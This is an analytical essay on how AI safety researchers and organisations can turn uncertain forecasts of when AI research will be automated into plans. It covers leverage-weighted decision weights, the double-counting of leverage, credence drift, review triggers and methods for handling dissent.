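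Kerr and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from another Covid study, in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. The forecasting group AI Impacts, in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 research, concluded that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty. That seems right for unemployment, but it is only a reasonable guess for AI timelines, because none of the ranges in these experiments were nearly as wide as 3 to 100 years.

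### Too many numbers

Our researcher's full report gives a credence of 30% and a decision weight of 56% for the same event. None of these experiments tested such a pair, and it could easily confuse people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening in which even a single confidence interval confused the less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information. The more-educated women generally wanted patients to see the interval.

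Readers of Ord's essay for Forethought disagreed about how much detail the public could follow. One suggested giving the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, since American universities report applicants' test scores similarly. Another thought three numbers would be even more confusing than two for over 90% of people.

Our researcher can avoid most of this by leaving out the 56% when she speaks to the public. Only people dividing up money or staff time need it. Everyone else needs the 30% and an explanation, in words, of why she is working on the early scenario. She should still keep the 56% in her written report, clearly labelled, so that she doesn't give it when someone asks for her forecast.

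Journalists may drop even the 30%. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles says that very uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes". A caveat elsewhere on the page may not prevent this. Newspapers mixed up the dates in January, even though the foreword to *AI 2027* had for about two months included a note explaining that 2027 was only the single most likely year.

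Forecasters have more control over which number is easiest to quote. A reporter would have to deliberately remove the probability from "a 30% chance by the end of 2028", but "we have three years" doesn't include one. In November, the AI Futures Project kept most of its qualifications below the headline, when it could have put more of them in the headline itself. "AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027" would have been about as short, and would have given reporters both the predicted event and the uncertainty about it.

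### When people copy the forecast

A clearly stated credence is also easier to copy. Suppose three colleagues have independent impressions of 50%, 20% and 20%. They speak in turn, and each gives the average of her own impression and the forecasts she has already heard. The first says 50%, and the other two say 35%. A newcomer who averages these forecasts gets 40%, because the first speaker's impression has two-thirds of the weight. If all three had stated their own impressions, the newcomer would have got 30%.

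In a footnote to his reply to Ord on the Forethought essay, Greenblatt says that he usually gives probabilities closer to what he believed before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring makes his forecast a bit wider and its median later. He adds that he can't fully separate his views before and after deferring, because he formed them by talking to a wide range of people.

His practice helps a listener who is combining several people's opinions, but it could mislead one who just wants his best guess and hasn't read the footnote. Our researcher can serve both by giving both numbers, labelling the 30% as what she expects and the 20% as the figure to average with her colleagues' views.

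## How do you multiply probability by leverage without counting leverage twice?

To divide her effort between scenarios, a researcher should multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage once, then start from the probabilities again the next time she plans. If she starts from last year's weighted numbers instead, she multiplies by leverage again, and within a few years her spreadsheet can show one scenario as nearly certain without any new evidence.

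### The calculation

1. List scenarios that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, including that companies never fully automate AI research.
2. Give each scenario a credence, so that they add up to 100%.
3. Pick one scenario as the standard, with a leverage of 1, and estimate how much more or less a particular kind of work would do in each of the others.
4. Multiply each credence by its leverage.
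5. Divide each result by their total.

The first step is easy to get wrong because forecasters usually publish the chance that something will happen by a given date. If our researcher copies "30% by the end of 2028" and "50% by the end of 2032" into separate rows, she counts arrivals before 2029 twice. The second row should be 20%, the chance of arrival from 2029 through 2032.

In the third step, she has to use her own leverage. Delaney points out that people at leading AI companies should focus more on very short timelines than high-school students should, even if both groups have the same credences. Suppose everyone gives early automation a 30% probability. An engineer with a leverage of 5 should put 68% of her effort into that scenario, and a student with a leverage of 0.5 should put in 18%. An organisation that uses one leverage figure for its whole staff will give some of them bad advice.

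### Counting decisions instead of dates

The master's degree example near the start comes from tlevin's proposal for a "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage" distribution. The distribution starts from each period's share of the most important decisions about AI, rather than the chance that AI will arrive in that period.

The chance that AI research is automated by a given date can differ a lot from the share of important decisions made before that date. People have probably already made some of those decisions, and they will make others after AI can do its own research, when they decide how to use it. According to tlevin, Greenblatt sees roughly a 25% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by September 2028. But Greenblatt put only about 15% of the decisions' importance before 2029.

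| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share × leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Rescaled to 100% | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

A reader could easily mistake the 15% for a forecast, because Greenblatt's forecast used to be about 15%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. Of the three figures for the period before 2029, only the credence of nearly 30% is a claim about when AI will arrive. The 15% is that period's share of the decisions, and the 44% is its share of the effort.

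The leverage figures are the weakest part, because tlevin crudely adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

The calculation also requires separate estimates of importance and leverage. A decision's importance is how much it will affect the future, whoever makes it, and leverage is how much a particular person's work could improve it. If someone rates early decisions as important partly because safety researchers know the people making them, the first row already includes some leverage, and multiplying by three counts it again.

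### Feeding the answer back in

Suppose an organisation makes this table in its first year. The next year, someone mistakes the bottom row for the organisation's view of the future and multiplies it by leverage to make the new plan. Someone does the same the year after.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Multiplied once | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
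| Multiplied twice | 73% | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Multiplied three times | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0% |

Only the second row is a sensible plan. By the fourth row, the organisation has almost stopped preparing for the years after 2036, when it once expected 40% of the important decisions to be made. Our researcher's figure would rise in the same way, from 30% to 56%, 79% and then 92%.

Few people would make the mistake this mechanically, but rescaling the results makes it easier. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put ...* gives the same formula, probability multiplied by the difference you can make, and adds that you can rescale the result to make it more like "probability". Once the numbers add up to 100%, they look like credences. Writing them as hours or salaries would help, because people are unlikely to mistake "22 hours a week" for a forecast.

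When new evidence arrives, our researcher should update her credences first and can then multiply by leverage again. Suppose METR's report on Anthropic raises her credence in the scenario from 30% to 50%. Multiplying her new odds by a leverage of three gives a decision weight of 75%. Applying the news directly to her old decision weight of 56% would also give 75%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But if she then recorded 75% as her credence and multiplied the odds by three again, she would count leverage twice and get 90%.

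The shares in the proposal need the same treatment. They date from June 2026, before November, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Anyone who accepts the new forecasts would need to estimate the first row again.

### Leverage hidden in other numbers

Leverage can also get in twice within a single plan. One reader suggested to Delaney a grid with a row for each project, a column for each timeline and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. This is a good way to compare projects, but the cells already record how much each project would do if a scenario came true. Our researcher should therefore combine them using her credence of 30% and not her decision weight of 56%. The values here are invented:

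| Project | Value if automation comes before 2029 | Value if it comes later | Average using 30% | Average using 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing today's models | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Training new researchers | 1 | 8 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| A law on reporting accidents | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The correct average favours training new researchers. If she uses 56%, testing comes first, because she counts its three-to-one advantage in the early scenario twice, once in testing's row and again in the 56%.

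A single fact can also inflate the leverage estimate itself. People often rate problems by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little work others are doing) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be* describes evaluations that give one observation far too much weight because it fits under all three headings. For example, if hardly anyone works on a problem, evaluators can count it as neglected, as important because the lack of work has left it serious, and as tractable because the best approaches are still untried.

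Suppose a shortage of people makes our researcher's work twice as valuable in the early scenario. If she doubles her estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, she gets a leverage of eight instead of two, and her decision weight rises from 46% to 77%. She can avoid this by holding neglectedness fixed when she judges the other two, asking how tractable the problem is compared with others that are equally neglected. tlevin went further in a March 2025 post in *tlevin's Quick takes*, arguing that neglectedness is only a clue to tractability and that people should look directly at importance and tractability.

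The LessWrong discussion about planning contains a less obvious version of the problem. The person who asked the question was inclined to plan for the futures in which humanity survives, and expected those to have longer timelines. Another commenter asked why one shouldn't plan for the futures in which it fails, since those are the ones that need help. Suppose our researcher gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving early automation and an 80% chance of surviving later automation. Automation then came early in 21% of the futures where humanity survives and 52% of those where it doesn't, but her credence in early automation is still 30%.

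The same commenter proposed measuring leverage by the chance of disaster minus its square. This is largest when the chance is 50% and falls to zero when survival or disaster is certain. The measure makes sense if a given amount of work changes the odds of survival by the same factor in every scenario. For our researcher, it gives 0.25 for early automation and 0.16 for later, so early automation has about 1.6 times the leverage and gets a decision weight of 40%. But if she started from the 52% instead of the 30%, she would count the danger of early automation twice and get 63%.

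### How much does the multiplier matter?

Since the proposal's multipliers are guesses, it is worth seeing what happens when the first one changes and the rest stay the same.

| Leverage before 2029 | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 34% | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5 | 56% | 19% | 15% | 10% |

An organisation dividing its budget can't ignore a difference between 20% and 56%, so it would do better to keep the whole range in its plan than to adopt 44% because that is the middle figure.

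Someone with a single choice to make may need a much less precise estimate of leverage. The student considering a master's degree would lose the 15 points before 2029, multiplied by her leverage in that period, and gain 18 points afterwards. She should therefore skip the degree if her leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2, so it doesn't matter whether it is three or five. If the degree would double her later output instead of raising it by 40%, the threshold would be three, and her estimate would matter a great deal.

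*ITN 201*, a guide to the pitfalls of such estimates, recommends changing inputs together, as a different view of the world would change them. Suppose one colleague expects governments to do little about AI. She gives early automation a 25% probability, and because she expects later scenarios to stay neglected, she uses a leverage of one, so her decision weight is 25%. Another expects governments to slow the companies down and spend heavily on safety. He gives early automation only a 10% probability, but he thinks his work would count five times as much if automation came early, before the government money arrives. His decision weight is 36%, so he should prepare for early automation more than she does, though he thinks it much less likely.

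### Why leverage is easier to inflate than probability

Credences must add up to 100%, so raising one scenario's means lowering another's, but our researcher can raise a leverage score from three to six without lowering any other. She will also eventually find out whether companies automated their research before 2029, but she will never see how much good her work would have done in the scenario that didn't happen.

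She may overestimate leverage even if her guesses are unbiased, because she picks the project that looks best. *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. This exaggeration grows as the estimates become more uncertain. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that this should worry effective altruists, who choose among many causes on very uncertain evidence.

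If our researcher considers three projects for the early scenario, each with a true leverage of two and errors of that size, her estimate for the one she picks will average 2.85. Her decision weight will then be about 55% instead of 46%. She can correct for this by moving her estimate towards the leverage of a typical project, and moving it further the less she knows.

People can also exaggerate how neglected a scenario is. *ITN 201* warns against measuring what is at stake broadly and existing work narrowly. For example, someone might credit her project with a share of all the benefits of surviving early automation, but count only self-described AI safety researchers as working on the problem, leaving out security engineers and civil servants whose work also helps. The guide calls it "conclusion-laundering" when an estimate just restates its author's opinion in numbers.

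Even an honest estimate can overstate leverage if it averages the wrong quantity. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of extra work on a problem is inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will receive. Suppose a later problem is equally likely to get two or twenty times as much work as an early one. The average is eleven times as much, which suggests that early work has a leverage of eleven. But Cotton-Barratt notes that one should average the value of extra work, not the amount of work. Extra work on the later problem is worth either a half or a twentieth as much as extra work on the early one. These values average 0.275, so the leverage is only about 3.6.

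Leverage also falls as other people act on it. If a recruitment drive doubles the total effort that the early scenario will receive, our researcher's leverage in this model falls from 3 to 1.5 and her decision weight from 56% to 39%. If everyone in the field does the calculation separately, using last year's figures for who works on what, too many people could choose the same scenario. Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Without that information, nobody can say with much confidence which scenario is short of people.

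### Should a good project depend on timelines at all?

Some people see the need for this arithmetic as a sign of a bad project. Elmore (2025) argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that if every small change in a forecast affects someone's plan, the plan is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place". Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and thinks a pause would be worth seeking under a wide range of timelines.

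She had seen people abandon projects that might not reach their peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse. They were treating the median date as a deadline. Suppose a slow project does 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of good over four years, while a fast one does 3 units every year. If AI arrives after two years, both will have done 6 units, and if it arrives any later, the slow project will have done more.

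In *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes a similar calculation about writing another book, which he used to think there wasn't enough time left to do. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If the book would be twice as good as his next option provided it came out in time to matter, and that other option would have its effect at once, the book would be the better choice until he thought the chance of being too late was above 50%. This ignores any extra leverage from working now, which Ord says can sometimes matter more than the risk of being late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

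Several people who replied to Elmore agreed that changing plans from month to month is a mistake, but disagreed that timelines no longer matter. tlevin answered that timelines affect which US administration will make the key decisions, whether people should go to graduate school and how quickly donors should spend. Another commenter doubted that even campaigning for a pause was as robust as she thought, because a campaign has to decide how fast to use up its money and people, and whether to expect an alarming accident before it is too late to act.

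A third cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. Elmore replied that trying to time it was too clever, and that spreading the idea as soon as possible gives people longer to think about it. She may be right, but how much longer depends on when a crisis comes. If it were two months away, even starting immediately would give them little time. Her argument works better against constant small revisions than against using timelines at all.

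People can also persuade themselves that a favourite project is robust. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argued that theoretical work that would take humans decades is still worth starting, because AIs could finish it. One critic suspected that people who already do such research would like this argument for that reason, and guessed that short timelines make the research about ten times less useful. The argument is plausible if the AIs are trustworthy and somebody gives them the computing power, but those assumptions need probabilities too.

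In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages, but he wanted the field to keep a balanced portfolio. Our researcher can check how much her plan depends on the date by finding the credence at which her first choice changes. In the invented grid above, training new researchers comes first until her credence in early automation reaches 38%, and testing today's models comes first above that. If a report raises her credence from 30% to 33%, she needn't change her plans, but she should if it raises her credence to 45%. The reporting law never comes first, but it is worth 5 at any credence, so it would suit someone who can't decide between 20% and 60%.

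## What can organisations do to keep a planning scenario open to question?

An organisation can write down the scenario it is planning on, make one person responsible for checking it, and decide in advance what would make it change course. It can also seek criticism from people who really disagree. These steps take little effort, though nobody seems to have tested whether they prevent belief drift. Researchers have tested more elaborate methods on related problems, with mixed results.

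### An owner, a date and a trigger

Suppose our researcher runs a team of five whose plans assume that companies will automate AI research before 2029. Two years from now, the newest members may not know that the team chose this assumption. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

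*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions that would change the plan if they proved false, and work out which of them could fail in the period the plan covers. For each of those, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption getting safer or shakier. They then look for ways to influence whether the assumption holds and to prepare in case it fails. To prepare, they imagine a plausible world where it has already failed. Koehler's work on explanation suggests that this exercise should also make people less overconfident.

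British government analysts have a simpler tool. The template in Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide* includes the date of each assumption's next review, a red, amber or green rating for its quality, and a score for how sensitive the results are to it. Our researcher's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | An AI company will automate all its AI research by the end of 2028 |
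| Credence | 30% in January 2026 |
| Why the team plans on it | Its work would count three times as much |
| Owner | A colleague whose own project doesn't depend on the date |
| Next review | January 2027 |
| Trigger | A credence below 25%, when the early scenario would get less than half of the team's effort |

The review date matters because her credence should fall if nothing happens. In her full report, she gave automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028. If 2026 ends without it and she has learned nothing else, the 20 points she gave to 2027 and 2028 are out of a remaining 90, so her credence should drop to 22%. That is below the trigger, and her decision weight falls from 56% to 46%. If she still writes 30% in January 2027, she has in effect become more confident, and the owner should ask what evidence persuaded her. She would have a good answer after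 a year like 2026, but might not after a quiet one.

Drift would keep her credence above a trigger based on it, so she also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on her opinion. London's flood planners have one. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives a threshold for raising the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier. The threshold is based on the water level at Southend that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. Planners act when that level passes 5.24 metres above the national baseline.

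The planners also review a set of indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The first full review brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement for the barrier by 10 years, to 2040, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Sea levels are much easier to measure than progress towards automated AI research, though, and a team planning for 2028 can't wait five years between reviews.

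80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, made a similar promise when it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence. It said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would have a reasonably high threshold for changing its approach, but planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Its examples were general, such as new information about where AI was heading. A commenter, untanglerfish, asked it to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

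The organisation's beliefs changed anyway. Its announcement referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, when the organisation changed this to "within the next decade" and explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. This is slight evidence against drift, because the organisation came to expect AGI later less than a year after betting on AI. It kept the strategy, which may well have been right, but outsiders could have judged that for themselves if it had published a trigger.

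### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

In mid-2025, a LessWrong contributor proposed a review date for everyone who worries about AI risk. If the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in 2025, the contributor argued, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The contributor suspected that old emotional pain partly drew people to frightening predictions, and that disaster would therefore always seem close. The contributor compared the review date to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far.

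The most common objection was that 2028 was too early. Commenters expected the world to still look fairly normal then, even on many short timelines. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2035. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, their 50% estimate should fall to about 44%, which gives them little reason to rethink their career.

One commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would make more sense, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then. But the contributor thought waiting that long would mean a lot of pointless suffering and wasted talent if the fears were mistaken. Another commenter suggested watching for earlier signs, such as whether companies were starting to build five-gigawatt training systems in 2027 or 2028. Watching for such signs seems better than relying on either date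 alone, because people can check them and they bear directly on how fast AI will improve.

Others asked why anyone should wait to question a scenario. If fear is distorting people's judgment, they can start dealing with it now, and they can adjust their forecasts a little whenever evidence arrives. This argument is good for beliefs but weaker for plans, because a team that reopened its strategy with every piece of news would struggle to finish anything.

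The proposal's test was also weak. The contributor admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and someone who has drifted towards believing in an early date can always point to something that has changed. The contributor apparently gave up the idea of waiting for 2028 after these exchanges. Naming a date in advance is still sound, but a team should choose the date using its own forecast and write down what it expects to have seen by then.

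### Separating forecasters from planners

US intelligence analysts estimate what is likely, and other officials decide what to do about it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) forbids analysts to let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgments.

Several of its other rules would help against drift. Analysts must state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their conclusion. When a major judgment differs from an earlier one, they must explain what new information or reasoning led to the change.

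They must also use fixed terms for probabilities. "Unlikely" means 20–45% and "likely" means 55–80%, so if our researcher's estimate drifted from 30% to 56%, she would have to change her wording and justify the change. But her estimate could rise from 30% to 44% and still be "unlikely", which is a good reason to record the number as well.

These rules might have caught the shifts in British assessments of Iraqi plague. The committee responsible had the job of judging intelligence, not making policy, so separating those roles wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

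It is also hard to tell how well the American rules work. The agencies review samples of their reports against the standards, but van Gelder (2019) questioned in *The ODNI Rating Scale* whether the scoring method was reliable or valid. Even a perfect score would show only that analysts had followed the rules, and they could still be wrong.

The American system includes annual training and an ombuds, an independent official who hears analysts' complaints in confidence. A team of five can't copy it. If one member did nothing but forecast, the team would have a fifth fewer people for its other work. It could instead use forecasts by outsiders, preferably including some whose own plans assume later dates.

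### Working on several scenarios

An organisation that takes several scenarios seriously has less reason to treat one of them as settled. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies this idea to the difficulty of making advanced AI safe, which is a separate question from when such AI will arrive.

In the company's optimistic scenarios, existing methods are nearly good enough to make advanced AI safe, and the company might turn to helping governments with AI's wider effects. In the intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible but enough research can prevent it, so the company would look for safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so the company would gather evidence of this and persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of such AI.

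Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios because it thought safety research would probably make the most difference there. That reason didn't depend on those scenarios being the most likely, and Anthropic also worked on finding out which scenario was real. Better ways of testing whether a system is safe would be useful in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios alike. The company warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful, so it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

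Anthropic also described its research plans as "short-term bets" and acknowledged a possible bias similar to drift. It thought very rapid AI progress more likely than not, but added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The essay shows what Anthropic intended in 2023, but not whether planning this way kept its staff open-minded.

A whole field can prepare properly for three futures even though a small team usually can't. One reply to the 2028 proposal quoted an argument that funders can collectively fund the wrong mix of projects even if they all hold the same correct belief. If each pays only for the few projects it ranks highest, projects that help within ten years get all the money, leaving none for those that take thirty. A small team can therefore reasonably plan for one scenario, as long as funders check that other teams are working on the others.

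### Updating and scoring forecasts

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning to update its forecasts every quarter. Its April update lists the reasons for each change, so readers can see if a forecast changes without a stated reason.

Publishing forecasts could make people reluctant to change them, though this group has moved its dates both earlier and later. The updates also take several people's time, but our researcher could do a basic version in an hour by sending colleagues her new probability, last quarter's, and the reason for any difference.

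Scoring a set of forecasts can reveal errors that nobody would notice in a single one. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts weren't confident enough, and that moving the probabilities further from 50% removed much of the error. Our researcher can score her predictions about the next six months, and she should include some that would count against her scenario if they came true.

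### Does structured analysis help?

Intelligence agencies also train analysts in step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well the evidence in each row fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. She then adds up only the negative ratings in each column and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

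This can favour an explanation that almost nothing supports. For example, an explanation with three zeros, a 1 and a −1 ranks above one with four ratings of 2 and one of −2.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) in an experiment with 50 British analysts. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day of training in ACH and then use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him.

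| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on key facts | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

ACH encouraged some good habits but didn't lead to better answers, perhaps because the trained analysts mostly ignored how common each tribe was. Our researcher would make the equivalent mistake if she asked how well the latest news fits early automation but forgot that she started at 30%. Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method by counting supporting evidence, which was sensible. Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH on 191 law students in 2020 and found that it didn't change how likely the students thought it was that a suspect was guilty.

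Neither trial lasted long enough to test for drift, and the tribe puzzle was much more clear-cut than a forecast about AI. Still, the trials give our researcher little reason to spend half a day of everyone's time on the full method. She could just ask how likely each piece of news would be under each scenario, which is the method's most useful question, and combine the answers with her starting credences.

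A companion paper on the same 50 analysts suggests an easier step. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained one. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% reduced the average error by 35%. For example, someone who gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would take five points off each. A team that discusses only early automation never has to make its probabilities add up, so our researcher should ask for everyone's probabilities for the later periods too.

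### Real and assigned dissent

People seem to learn more from someone who really disagrees with an assumption than from someone a manager has asked to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two in an experiment, and Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes its design. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some groups, a fourth person argued for a high payment. Participants heard either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it.

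The researchers had written the dissenter's arguments in advance, so the group heard the same arguments from a sincere dissenter as from a devil's advocate. But the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for their original view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The real dissenter led groups to more and better solutions than any devil's advocate did, including one who was known to agree with the side she had to argue. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

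An assigned devil's advocate may still be useful where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked groups of three to divide money between two options. Some groups disagreed at the start, and some had a devil's advocate. Groups with both real disagreement and an advocate became less likely to keep backing a losing choice. The experiment was about how people divided money, not what they believed, but an organisation stuck on an old scenario has much the same problem.

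The role might also change the advocate's own beliefs, just as debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study changed theirs after being assigned a side to argue. If our researcher had to argue for later automation every few months, this might offset a little of the effect of arguing for the early date in her grant applications, even if she persuaded none of her colleagues.

Her team probably already has some real disagreement about the scenario, hidden by its shared plan. She can bring it out by having everyone write down how likely they think the scenario is before the meeting, then asking whoever wrote the lowest number to speak first. If all five numbers are close together, she should invite someone from outside the team.

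### What can a small team afford?

80,000 Hours chose to focus on AI safety partly because it had too few people to cover it well alongside everything else. It expected events to speed up and wanted its staff to move faster and coordinate better. A small organisation that keeps reopening its strategy may lose that speed and coordination, and its staff may find it hard to commit to work they are always asked to doubt.

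Scheduled reviews take less time than this objection suggests. If all five members of our researcher's team spend half a day on a review every quarter, they use ten of the team's roughly 1,100 working days a year, or about 1%. That is worth it if the reviews have a 5% chance of catching a mistake that would have wasted a fifth of the year's work. A full-time internal critic would use 20% of the team's time and would have to find far more mistakes to be worthwhile.

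A review date can also help people stay committed. Someone with doubts in February can write them in the register and get on with her work, knowing the team will discuss them in April. Only a trigger should bring the discussion forward.

The objection that reviews take too much time is strongest for long reviews. If the team has two years left, a month spent rethinking everything uses about 4% of that time. But a team with little time also has less chance to recover from a bad plan, and when AI is changing quickly, an annual review may come too late. So short timelines favour brief, frequent reviews.

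On these figures, a team of five has time for the register, the quarterly review, a set of probabilities that adds up to 100%, and a hearing for whoever disagrees most. It should skip the ACH training and leave separate forecasting staff and work on several scenarios to larger organisations. If it has time for only one safeguard, it should write the credence and the date beside the assumption, because a later reviewer can't recover them from anyone's memory.
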